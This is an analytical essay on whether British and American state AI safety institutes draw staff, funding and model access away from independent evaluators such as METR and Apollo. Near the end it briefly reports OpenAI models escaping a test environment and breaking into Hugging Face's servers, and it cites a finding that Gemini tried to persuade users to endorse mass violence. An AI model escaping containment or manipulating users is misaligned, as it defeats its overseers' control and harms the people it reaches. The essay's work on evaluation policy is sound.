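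AISI can draw researchers away from independent evaluators even though its pay is low. The formula above applies even when the state pays less than the market rate. If someone who would otherwise have worked at Apollo accepts a lower salary at AISI, Apollo still has one fewer candidate. In its listing, AISI promises pre-release access to several frontier models, ample computing power, freedom to publish, and work with the prime minister's AI adviser. An independent evaluator can match the freedom to publish, but usually not the rest. Researchers who care more about influence than pay are also the most likely to consider a nonprofit, so AISI probably competes more closely with independent evaluators than a comparison of salaries would suggest.

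AISI and METR can also recruit abroad, so their pool of candidates extends beyond London and the San Francisco Bay Area. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, although some posts require security vetting and several years of residence in Britain. In a job listing, METR (2026) offers to sponsor an American work visa that is exempt from the annual cap.

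### The exception that sped up AISI's hiring

In its first months, AISI was at a disadvantage to competing employers because British civil servants are normally hired through fair and open competition, which is slow. The people AISI wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

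In 2024 AISI took the problem to the commission, which regulates civil service recruitment and can legally exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. AISI's parent department argued that the team had to start work quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. The commission created a new arrangement, the class approval, which let AISI appoint a small number of people without asking permission for each one. The role and the selection process had to meet agreed conditions, including several technical and behavioural interviews. The commission allowed more appointments once it was satisfied with AISI's reporting, and it has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

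Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, said the process "enabled us to compete successfully" for people sought by employers around the world. That is fairly direct evidence that the exception helped AISI draw candidates away from other employers, though Leung didn't say which ones. The commission describes the recruits as among the most sought-after people in their fields, which suggests that AI companies were the main rivals.

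The exception may also lead more people to leave eventually. The commission describes exceptions as a way to obtain specialist skills for a fixed period, and someone appointed for two years has to think about the next job from the start.

AISI's demand for staff comes in bursts. Its careers page has at times listed no research vacancies, and the expression of interest was for people who could not find a suitable opening. The £120 million that the Treasury announced in October 2026 could change this. If it comes to £40 million a year and half of that goes on researchers costing £200,000 each, including pensions and overheads, AISI could hire about 100 more people, roughly doubling its technical staff. The damage to independent evaluators would depend a good deal on whether it hired them over one year or three.

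### Where people have moved

The most prominent move from an independent evaluator to the state is Paul Christiano's. *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, an interview transcript from The Transcript Desk, describes how Barnes started ARC Evals with Christiano in 2022 and turned it into METR in December 2023. Christiano then became one of the first appointments at the American institute, as his former colleague there Christina Knight recalls in the podcast interview *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025). METR lost one of its two founders but kept the other, grew to 35 people and became the best-known independent evaluator. The case therefore doesn't show lasting harm from state recruitment, although METR might have grown faster with Christiano.

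Knight moved in the opposite direction, from senior policy adviser at the American institute to running safety and evaluations at Scale AI, a company that supplies developers with training data and also builds tests of their models. Her move brought institute experience to a private organisation that does evaluation, but Scale is an imperfect example of an independent evaluator because its business depends on the developers.

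Burns left Anthropic, a developer, and moved across the country after the Trump administration chose him to lead CAISI. The White House pushed him out after four days, reportedly because of his link to Anthropic, with which it was in dispute. The episode did not directly harm independent evaluators, but it may make other researchers warier of working for the American government, which would lead some of them to join nonprofits instead.

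Several people have left developers for independent work. Barnes was an alignment researcher at OpenAI before founding ARC Evals. In September 2026, Joe Benton announced that he was moving from Anthropic's safety team to METR. He explained in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition leads every frontier company to invest too little in safety. Josh Engels of Google DeepMind also left for independent safety research that month, according to *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (International Business Times, 2026).

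Researchers like Benton matter a lot to the argument about crowding out because a safety researcher who leaves a developer on principle could reasonably go to METR, Apollo or AISI. If AISI had hired Benton, METR would have lost a potential hire, which departure records would not show.

The clearest case of a move from evaluators towards developers involves Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress and tests models. *Why eval startups fail* (2025) describes how three Epoch AI researchers who had been evaluating AI agents left to found a startup that builds tools for training agents. They moved from measuring models to helping others improve them, though they did not join a developer.

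These cases show that people move in every direction, but they are weak evidence of how often, because only famous researchers' job changes make the news. The record also has gaps after leadership changes. AISI's careers page now describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director, and what such people do next would be evidence for or against crowding out.

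### Are developers the larger drain?

AI developers probably draw far more researchers away from independent evaluators than government institutes do, because they employ many more people and have a stronger financial reason to hire them. *Why eval startups fail* notes that a successful round of training can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more to a developer, while an evaluation can earn no more than the largest contract someone will sign for it. Researchers who are good at finding a model's weaknesses are often good at fixing them too, and developers have much more money to pay for that work.

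In the discussion of Anthropic's scaling policy, Barnes roughly compared how many staff at METR and Anthropic had previously held full-time technical safety jobs. Barnes counted two or three at METR and named thirty at Anthropic, allowing for a couple of mistakes. Of those thirty, twenty-one had worked on safety at other developers and nine came from universities or nonprofits. Another participant concluded that Anthropic, unlike METR, had greatly reduced the number of safety researchers available elsewhere. Barnes is not a neutral judge of METR's effect, but anyone can check the names.

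In the same discussion, one participant criticised the evaluators, estimating that around 60% of the AI safety community's talent and funding had gone into plans built on testing models and making commitments based on the results. The participant saw METR and Apollo as the biggest employers of this talent after the developers. Barnes replied that AISI was a lot larger than either. If that is right, AISI is a serious competitor for researchers among organisations other than the developers, though a minor one in the market as a whole.

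The developers' size gives state institutes many places to recruit from besides METR and Apollo, which lowers the chance that any given recruit comes from an independent evaluator. But it also means that an evaluator that loses someone to the state has to outbid a developer for the replacement. In the worked example, evaluators accounted for more than half of the losses despite having only a fifth of the jobs, because developers hardly reduced their hiring when pay rose.

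### Training people for the evaluators

Defenders of state institutes can reply that an institute's recruits can later work for independent evaluators. A security engineer who has never tested a frontier model could join an institute, get access to several unreleased ones, and move to an independent evaluator three years later with experience that few nonprofits could have provided. AISI's listing invites cyber security experts and software engineers at all levels of seniority, and the institute pays for their learning and development. Knight has argued that many independent researchers lack the computing power for thorough safety research, which governments can afford. On that view, people can learn some things at an institute that they could not have learned outside one.

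Institutes can offset the loss of researchers if enough of the people they train later join independent evaluators. As a rough calculation, if a recruit stays at an institute for three years and reduces independent evaluators' staff by 0.08 of a researcher during that time, as in the example with responsive supply, the loss is about a quarter of a researcher-year. If former institute staff who join independent evaluators stay for five years, one recruit in twenty has to make that move to offset the loss. With nearly fixed supply, the loss is 1.3 researcher-years, and about one recruit in four has to make the move. Only people who would not otherwise have worked for an evaluator count towards these shares. Someone who left METR for AISI and then returned would add experience but no new researcher.

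One in twenty is an easy target, but one in four would be hard to reach because developers pay so well. Knight's move to Scale is one of the few such moves on public record so far. The training argument is a reasonable prediction with very little evidence behind it, though that may change as the institutes get older.

### What staffing data would settle it

The most useful figures would come from job offers. For each technical recruit since 2023, AISI and CAISI could publish the type of previous employer and ask, in confidence, which other offers the recruit turned down. The previous employers would show how many recruits came from independent evaluators, and the declined offers would show which candidates those evaluators tried and failed to hire. The Civil Service Commission already requires exceptional appointments at senior grades to be published, but the researchers who do most of the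 testing may fall below that level.

METR, Apollo and other evaluators would need to supply the remaining data on how long each vacancy stayed open, whether the replacement was as experienced as the person who left, and where candidates who refused an offer went instead. If evaluators fill most posts within two or three months with people of similar ability, state hiring is not shrinking them, however many staff they lose to it. But if senior posts stay empty for a year and most of the preferred candidates went to AISI, state hiring is reducing their senior staff, who matter most.

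The class approvals, an administrative change that sped up AISI's hiring in 2024, offer a rare chance to test directly whether faster government hiring makes it harder for independent evaluators to recruit. A researcher could compare how long Apollo, which, like AISI, is based in London, took to fill posts before and after the change, and subtract any change at METR over the same period to remove the effect of growing worldwide demand. The comparison would be imperfect because the two evaluators differ in pay and specialism, AISI recruits internationally, and the first approvals covered only a few people.

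## Whether developers and donors pay less when the state tests for free

Independent evaluators get most of their money from developers, who buy tests, and from donors. Either group could decide that a state institute already covers the work.

### What developers gain from an outside test

Developers want outside tests partly to learn about their own models. AISI found biological vulnerabilities in GPT-5, and OpenAI paid nothing to learn of them. A commercial team looking for the same kind of flaw afterwards would have had less to find.

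A hypothetical example shows how free state testing can lower what a developer will pay for a commercial test. Suppose a model's safeguards have 20 flaws, and the developer would pay $50,000 to learn of each one. A commercial evaluator that finds 60% of them finds 12, so its test is worth $600,000. Now suppose a state institute has already found half of the flaws, and that the two tests find flaws independently. Only 6 of the evaluator's 12 are then new, and its test is worth $300,000. An evaluator that charges $200,000 would keep its contract, but one that charges $400,000 would have to cut its price or lose the work. More generally, if the free test finds a share q of the flaws and the paid test finds a share p, the share found only by the paid test is p(1 − q).

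In practice, two teams with similar training and software would probably find many of the same flaws, so the paid test would add even less. But a virologist who tests a model after a team of hackers will find almost as much as if the hackers had never tested it. A free test can also make a paid one more valuable. If AISI finds ten flaws where the developer expected two, the developer may reasonably suspect there are more and pay somebody else to look.

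Developers also want other people to believe that their models are safe enough. A state institute is well placed to persuade them because the developer isn't paying it. CAISI's unpublished tests don't help with this, though, because the public doesn't hear about them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the relevant information, some of which is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. The company therefore shows the information to outside evaluators, who share their evidence and conclusions. A state test of the finished model can only partly replace this review because it reveals little about how the company makes decisions.

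A free test can replace a paid one for legal compliance only if it meets the law's requirements. AISI's voluntary tests would probably not count as the independent third-party audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

Free state testing should therefore most harm firms that look for flaws in finished models, especially in cyber security and biology, where AISI is strong. It should have little effect on firms that audit companies.

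### Which evaluators sell to developers

METR takes no money from developers, so it has no sales to them to lose. METR's *Why donate?* explains that it also cannot accept donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction, which rules out many wealthy people who care about AI safety. A developer that already supplies AISI could give METR fewer free tokens, which would reduce METR's access but not its income.

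Irregular is the clearest example of a firm that sells tests. Holmes reports in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired it to find out how people might use their models for cyber-attacks or fraud. In *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, Irregular says it has raised $80 million, led by the venture capital firms Sequoia and Redpoint, and has "millions" in annual revenue. It also works with the British government on testing models' hacking ability.

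Irregular should be among the first evaluators to lose business to free government testing, because AISI also tests hacking ability and has access to models from the same three developers. All three have still paid Irregular, so free testing has not eliminated demand for paid testing, though it may have reduced it. Irregular might have had twice the revenue without AISI, and nobody outside the company knows whether it has had to lower its prices. Its investors may also care more about its defensive security tools than about its testing.

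Apollo is harder to classify. It began as a nonprofit project that relied on donors, including the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* describes a grant of $2,178,700, which followed earlier support in June 2023. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. One reason it gave was that market demand for its safety research and evaluations was growing fast, and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand. The announcement doesn't include what developers pay for evaluations, or whether all of them pay.

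Crowding out would reduce demand, but Apollo says demand is growing. It has just raised money from investors, though, which gives it good reason to say so. Apollo is using the new investment to build a separate business that sells software for monitoring AI coding agents. Software is easier to sell in large quantities than made-to-order tests, which is enough to explain the decision. Competition from free tests could also push an evaluator into other products, but Apollo doesn't mention AISI as a reason. Donors still pay for part of Apollo's governance work and research.

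Equistamp, a for-profit company, provides engineers who build tests and the software to run them. Its named clients include METR, AISI and the European Commission but no developers, so free state testing brings it work. Its main problem has been getting paid on time, and a government can evidently strain a small evaluator's finances even while giving it business. In *Operating capital for AI safety evaluation infrastructure*, an application for $400,000, Equistamp said it had $192,000 in operating capital and paid its staff weekly. Its clients generally paid after 30 days, but the Commission paid every six months. Equistamp could therefore afford salaries of about $192,000 a month and had to turn down projects. If all its clients had paid as slowly as the Commission, the same capital would have covered $32,000 a month.

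Epoch AI gets most of its money from grants but also does paid work. Its *Funders* page lists clients and partners including OpenAI, for which it developed the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and Google DeepMind and xAI, for which it evaluated models. Epoch tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't accidentally subsidise its clients. State institutes concentrate on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, so they are unlikely to take much of this work.

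### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

The largest known commitment by a developer to outside evaluation came after free state testing was well established. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting company Accenture would work inside it as evaluators. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking the models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

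Anthropic's half comes to at least $200 million a year, more than twice AISI's regular funding of £66 million. The comparison is rough because money for building capacity differs from fees for tests, and neither company has published a budget. But Anthropic could have kept its money and relied on the free tests it already gets from both state institutes.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is good evidence that free state tests do not replace embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access to its live internal systems. Accenture's evaluators are supposed to observe models during training, talk to employees and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, while state institutes mostly just test the models. The arrangement is much weaker evidence that free tests do not replace ordinary paid testing, since Anthropic could pay for embedded evaluators and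 still cancel a contract for a hacking test that AISI does for free.

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks a pooled fund or a government should pay for evaluators, but neither source of money exists yet. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, so it depends on Anthropic as both a customer and a software supplier.

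If a government took over the cost of evaluation, Anthropic would spend less on it, but the same evaluators could be doing the same work, with less reason to please the company they were assessing. Anyone who counted only developers' payments would mistake this for crowding out. A fall in those payments is a loss only if it leads to less independent evaluation.

Accenture may be a bigger threat to smaller evaluators than AISI is. It can hire on a much larger scale, and a developer with one big contractor may not want to manage several small ones. Anthropic hasn't settled on a single evaluator so far. In October it was also working with METR and SecureBio, and it described early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models.

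### Model credits for Britain's biosecurity lab

Developers also provide resources directly to governments. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab, with up to £200 million in additional support from OpenAI and Anthropic. This additional support is in kind, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical help.

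This doesn't mean independent evaluators have £200 million less available to them. Credits probably cost the developers much less than their face value, and SecureBio could not pay its biologists with them. The lab's work also differs from an evaluator's, because it will use AI to detect and monitor biological threats, while evaluators test whether AI could help someone create them.

SecureBio's work for Anthropic shows how different the two jobs are. *SecureBio*, an online digest of material from Anthropic's model card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists several tests that the nonprofit helped develop. One has a model work through a long series of tasks involved in acquiring a dangerous pathogen. Another has it try to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a harmful virus and still get past checks by companies that make DNA to order. The new lab has no announced role in building such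 tests. AISI is a closer rival because it already looks for biological vulnerabilities, but Anthropic still named SecureBio as one of its evaluators in October.

The lab will probably have little effect on SecureBio's income from testing AI models, but it could do more harm to the part of SecureBio that looks for new pathogens by sequencing genetic material in wastewater. A donor who had been paying for early warning of pandemics might conclude that Britain was now doing the job. The lab will also want biologists who understand AI, and there are few of them. But it may need outside help with methods or data, and SecureBio, an obvious candidate to provide it, could gain a customer.

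### Why donors might cut back

Economists have an argument for why government spending on a cause might not increase the total spent on it at all. Suppose a donor gives $10 million a year to AI evaluation because she wants more of it and doesn't care who pays. The government then taxes her an extra $1 million and spends it on evaluation.

1. If she cuts her gift to $9 million, there is as much evaluation as before.
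2. Her tax has gone up by $1 million and her gift has gone down by $1 million, so she has as much left for everything else as before.
3. She preferred this combination when she first decided how much to give, and no new combination has become available that she would like better.
4. She therefore cuts her gift by $1 million, and the government has added nothing.

This is full crowding out, with a coefficient of −1. Peter Warr proved a closely related result in *The Private Provision of a Public Good is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (1983). If the government takes money from one donor and gives it to another, the second donor's gifts rise by as much as the first donor's fall. In *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986), Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian worked out when both results fail, such as when the government taxes people who were giving nothing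 or takes more from donors than they were giving.

AISI is far from meeting the conditions for exact neutrality. British taxpayers fund it, and hardly any of them donate to METR, many of whose listed supporters are American foundations. AISI's budget lets such a foundation have as much evaluation as before while spending more on other causes. How much the foundation cuts its own gifts depends on α, the fraction of any extra money it would spend on evaluation. When the state provides another $1 of evaluation, the foundation wants the total to rise by only α dollars, so it gives 1 − α dollars less. If α is one third, the coefficient is −0.67. For an ordinary household, which would spend almost none of a pay rise on AI evaluation, the coefficient would be close to −1.

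If donors saw no difference between money spent by AISI and money spent by METR, a large enough state programme should stop their gifts altogether. AISI's funding of £66 million a year is several times what METR raised in 2024, so on that assumption most donors should have stopped giving to METR by now, unless they had also come to want far more evaluation than before.

In papers published in 1989 and 1990, James Andreoni offered one reason why donors don't behave like this. People may enjoy giving itself, as well as valuing what their gifts achieve, and he called this enjoyment a warm glow. A donor gets it from her own $10 million gift but not from government spending, so she cuts her gift by less than the government spends.

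Warm glow is probably a weaker motive for foundations, because their professional staff give away other people's money, though foundations do like to be associated with successful organisations. A better reason for them to keep funding METR is that it isn't part of a government. If a donor wants an evaluator that can contradict ministers as well as developers, AISI cannot replace METR, however good its tests are.

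### What happens to donations when charities get public money

Andreoni and Abigail Payne tested the theory on American charities. *Do Government Grants to Private Charities Crowd Out Giving or Fund-Raising?* (2003) found that charities spent significantly less on fundraising after receiving government grants. Donations could therefore fall even if no donor cared about the grant, because fewer people were asked to give. *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (2011) used data on more than 8,000 charities to separate this effect from donors' own response to the grants. A dollar of government money reduced private donations by about 75 cents, nearly all of it because the charities cut back on fundraising.

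That estimate concerns grants that charities receive, whereas most of AISI's money pays for its own work. A charity that receives a grant can relax its fundraising because the grant pays some of its bills. METR receives no money from AISI's own tests, so it has no reason to ask donors for less. It might even put more effort into explaining why donors should support it as well. If METR doesn't reduce its fundraising, the only remaining effect is that donors may choose to give less, and Andreoni and Payne found that this direct response is small.

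In AI evaluation, though, the direct response could be larger. Most donors to a local charity don't know whether it has just received a government grant. A few large funders pay for much of AI evaluation, and their staff follow AISI closely, so they are more likely to react to its budget.

The 75-cent figure is more relevant to the money METR gets from AISI. If METR behaved like the average charity, $1 million from AISI would leave it only about $250,000 better off. But METR doesn't seem to have reduced its fundraising, judging by how much it has raised since.

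### What donors have given

METR received $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. It was raising money much faster by August 2026, when an entry in its *Updates* reported around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months.

Donors have committed $71 million to METR, which they may pay over several years. If each of METR's 35 staff cost $500,000 a year, the total would pay for all of them for about four years. METR must therefore expect either to grow a lot or to have little trouble paying its staff for some time. This fits Beth Barnes's statement that hiring limits METR more than money does. It also means a moderate loss of donations would not have reduced METR's work much in 2026, because METR could not have hired enough people to spend the money.

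Epoch AI's grants have grown too, though less steadily. By the dates on Epoch's list, its main funder, Coefficient Giving, gave it about $7.1 million in 2023, $4.1 million in 2024 and $8.6 million in 2025. In October 2026 it made a single grant of $22.7 million, nearly as much as all its earlier grants to Epoch combined. The fall in 2024, just after the British and American institutes began work, could reflect crowding out, but yearly totals depend heavily on when a few large grants arrive. Epoch also spends much of its money on work other than testing models, such as a public tracker of data centres.

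This record is hard to reconcile with full crowding out, but it fits a coefficient of −0.2 about as well as one of zero. Donors have become more worried about AI, and many have become richer. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman 2026), which is critical of these groups' independence, traces connections between evaluators and billionaires who invest in AI companies. If those investments did well, donations could have grown regardless of what governments did. METR might have raised $90 million if AISI had not existed.

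The record also doesn't yet include any response to the extra £120 million for AISI. METR announced its $71 million two months before the Treasury announced that money. Epoch's $22.7 million grant came in the same month as the Treasury's announcement, but a funder normally takes longer than that to decide on a grant of that size. The first useful evidence will probably be what donors give in 2027, particularly to evaluators that do the same tests as AISI.

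### How one grant adviser thinks about the state

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving and runs a fund for global catastrophic risks, sees the government institutes as a reason to fund other evaluators. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) praises AISI and CAISI for their testing, but argues that they and the European AI Office are small teams that have to "rely on outside expertise simply to fulfil their basic mandates". On this view, a government that takes on more testing needs more outside help, so state and independent evaluation are complements.

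The fund's five grants, worth about $1.16 million in total, mostly fit this reasoning. About $763,000 went to three groups that work on evaluation. The largest grant, $500,000, went to the nonprofit FAR.AI, which had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence even though it refused the same request when asked directly. Google then built its own manipulation tests and reduced Gemini's compliance rate on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. FAR.AI is using the grant to develop manipulation tests for the European AI Office. Apart Research got $200,000 for similar work, and the EvalEval Coalition got $63,000 to make evaluation results easier to compare, using a data format that CAISI has adopted.

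None of the three grants paid for cyber or biological tests, which are AISI's strengths. Founders Pledge looks for gaps, and donors who do that will tend to move money away from work the state covers well. Total donations may not fall, but an evaluator that specialises in hacking tests could lose support while one that studies manipulation gains it. Five grants are too few to establish this pattern. AISI also studies how AI influences people's opinions, so Founders Pledge was willing to fund work in an area where a state institute was already active.

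Founders Pledge also gave the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, $100,000 for polling and communications to defend the country's AI safety institutions, because it believed political support for AISI had weakened. A donor that saw AISI as a replacement for its own grants would be unlikely to pay to keep it going. But Founders Pledge also asks people for money, so it has an incentive to stress how much the institutes still need private help.

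Its argument also depends on the institutes staying small. CAISI is small enough to need outside expertise for a long time. But AISI could roughly double its technical staff with its extra money and might then do some of the work that donors now pay nonprofits to do.

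## Access to unreleased models

Government institutes and independent evaluators often ask a developer for access to the same model in the same week. Whether they hinder each other depends on which parts of access run out when shared.

### What sharing uses up

A developer that shows AISI an internal report on a model can show METR the same report. It can also do some of the preparation once for all outside evaluators. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, before its release, OpenAI supplied a setup guide intended for outside evaluators in general.

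A shared usage quota runs out. If a developer gives all outside testers one connection, limits it to 200 million tokens a day and opens it eight days before release, the testers share 1.6 billion tokens. A state institute and an independent evaluator that each need 1.2 billion to finish their tests cannot both finish. An even split would give each two thirds of what it needs. If the institute goes first, the evaluator gets the remaining 400 million, a third of what it needs. The institute's use of 1.2 billion tokens then reduces the evaluator's by 800 million, so the crowd-out coefficient, measured in tokens, is −0.67.

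The developer could easily prevent this by adding four days of access or raising the daily limit to 300 million tokens, either of which would supply the missing 800 million. The evaluators could also divide the work if their tests overlapped by at least 800 million tokens and they trusted each other's results. Access is scarce because the developer keeps the quota small, though a larger quota would use computers that could otherwise serve customers or train the next model.

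Several evaluators can test an unreleased model at the same time. They compete for testing time only if the developer gives them access one after another, or if one evaluator's findings lead the developer to change the model while another is halfway through its tests.

A developer's staff time is harder to expand. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, asks for regular technical discussions before and during testing with the people who know the model best. They are probably busiest just before a release. Anthropic once said that working with METR took significant science and engineering support, though a critic doubted that just sharing a connection to the model could be so hard. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests standard contracts and company staff who act as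 liaisons for evaluators. Both would make admitting a second evaluator less work than admitting the first.

Developers may also become less willing to share secrets as more outside teams get access, because each team adds to the risk of a leak. If each team brings a 2% chance of a serious leak, two teams make it about 4% and five make it about 10%. A developer that accepts no more than 5% would stop at two teams, so if a state institute is one of them, only one place is left for all other evaluators.

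Evaluators work hard to limit the risk of leaks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename. AISI uses separate codenames for each company and each test, and follows government security procedures. However, METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A developer worried about leaks might prefer to trust a government, so state institutes could crowd out independent evaluators even if they used none of those evaluators' token quota.

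### Shorter testing windows

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share one connection with other testers and soon reached its usage cap, so they could not run large or thorough evaluations in time. The shared-quota example is therefore close to how testers describe their work.

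Short access windows also limit government institutes. AISI's early estimates were that quick automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including time to check and report the results. Tests with more manual work take one to two weeks. The most thorough tests can take several weeks and can include experiments on how much a model helps people do something dangerous. A window of a few days is only long enough to run the automated tests, which AISI considers too weak to support strong claims by themselves.

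AISI is better placed than most evaluators to cope with short access windows. It designs and reviews its experiments and drafts the report before it gets the model, so that it can start testing immediately. A team of a hundred can also do more at once than a team of ten. Short windows may therefore shift evaluation towards government institutes even if they never ask for priority.

Axios blames the pace of releases and the rising cost of computing. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators get short windows and limited connections because developers grant access voluntarily, so evaluators have "to stay on their good side". Nobody in the article blames a state institute. This is only weak evidence against crowding out, because testers who share a connection may not know who else is on it or how much of the quota the others are using.

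Short access windows also existed before 2026. METR got an earlier version of GPT-4.5 only a week before OpenAI released the model in early 2025, according to a copy of METR's account kept by the Longterm Wiki. METR's first work with developers, on GPT-4 and Claude, dates from March 2023, several months before there was any government institute to compete with. METR has said it didn't have the access it needed for a proper evaluation in that early work.

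In the example, the independent evaluator would have finished within eight days if it had not shared the connection, or within twelve days while sharing it with the institute. It failed to finish because the window was short and the institute was testing at the same time, so it may be impossible to say how much each cause contributed. In practice, the developer controls both the window and the sharing, since it sets the release date and decides whether testers share a quota.

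The American agreements of May 2026 may make it possible to check whether state testing takes time or quota from independent evaluators. If it does, the evaluators' access should since have worsened more at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which were new to CAISI, than at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had agreements with it. The comparison would be imperfect because OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements at about the same time, and developers rarely publish how much time each tester had.

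Governments can also give evaluators more time. The Trump administration delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer. If testers can keep working during such a delay, every evaluator gains days the developer would not have granted. Testing earlier could also relieve the rush. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available sooner and resemble the release model. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wants outside tests during training, because a misaligned model could do harm inside the company before any release.

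### Who gets credit in system cards

System cards are the most convenient record of who tested a model. If state institutes were displacing independent evaluators, cards from 2024 would likely credit independent evaluators, with or without state institutes, and cards from 2026 would likely credit mostly state institutes.

The table sorts six models by their outside testers, according to system cards, evaluators or news reports. A test marked "Not confirmed" may still have taken place.

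| Model | State institute | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | Not confirmed | METR |
| GPT-5 (2025) | AISI | METR |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | AISI | SecureBio, which helped build tests |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | AISI | METR |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | AISI | Not confirmed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | Not confirmed | METR |

Three of the six models had both state and independent testing. The two OpenAI models are clearer cases than Mythos, because SecureBio may have contributed to the Mythos tests without running them. State testing evidently doesn't stop a developer from giving an independent evaluator access to the same model. But six models are far too few to show a trend, and the table includes only models that someone outside the company is known to have tested.

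Google shares models with AISI before release, but METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluation of a Google model. Other independent evaluators may have tested Google's models, so this doesn't show that only government institutes tested them.

METR's list is more useful for following a single evaluator over time. Since the start of 2024, METR has published eleven evaluations of models in partnership with a developer: three in 2024, six in 2025 and two in 2026. Eight covered an OpenAI model and four an Anthropic one, with one report covering both. The fall from six to two is consistent with crowding out, but this count includes only tests of particular models.

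METR's other work with developers grew much faster over the same two years. METR's website lists two such publications in 2025 and nine in 2026, including four reviews of Anthropic's own risk assessments and investigations inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. As early as January 2025, METR had argued that testing before release was an inadequate way to manage risk because models can be dangerous while still inside the company, so it seems to have moved on from ordinary pre-deployment tests by choice. AISI's testing may have made that choice easier, but even if it did, METR's work did not shrink.

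Even a count of every card from the three developers would have serious limits. Developers write the cards and decide whom to name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 names AISI in its headings on cyber and alignment tests, while three other headings refer only to external testing or red teaming. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. Firms that test under confidentiality agreements may never appear in a card, and CAISI's work is mostly absent from recent ones.

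A system card that credits METR is good evidence that METR had some access to the model, but a missing credit is weak evidence that it had none. A credit is also little indication of how much access a tester had, because a tester who had an early version for a week is credited the same way as one who had the final model for a month. Dates can mislead too, since METR published its partnership report on GPT-4o in August 2024, about three months after OpenAI released the model.

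### The access METR got in 2026

METR, an independent evaluator, received the deepest access on record after both state institutes were well established. This is the best evidence against the claim that governments are taking access away from other evaluators.

METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025. For that review, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering). They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the companies used and monitored AI internally, and how fast AI was improving.

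METR ran this pilot from 16 February to 16 March without tying it to any model's release. A tester that works between releases doesn't compete for access in the last days before one, although it still needs computing and staff time. If more independent evaluators worked on such a schedule, government institutes could take up much of the pre-release window without harming them much.

The companies kept a good deal of control. Each could leave the pilot at any point before approving the use of its non-public information, and readers would not have known. The companies could not veto METR's public report, but they saw a draft a week before publication. METR acknowledges that it designed the process partly to preserve its relationships with them, which it needs for future work.

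In March 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The second came after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face's servers. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research sent people to OpenAI for six days to investigate. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

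METR began a longer stay at Anthropic on 12 August. Over eleven weeks, it used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also gave METR a private version of its August risk report, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

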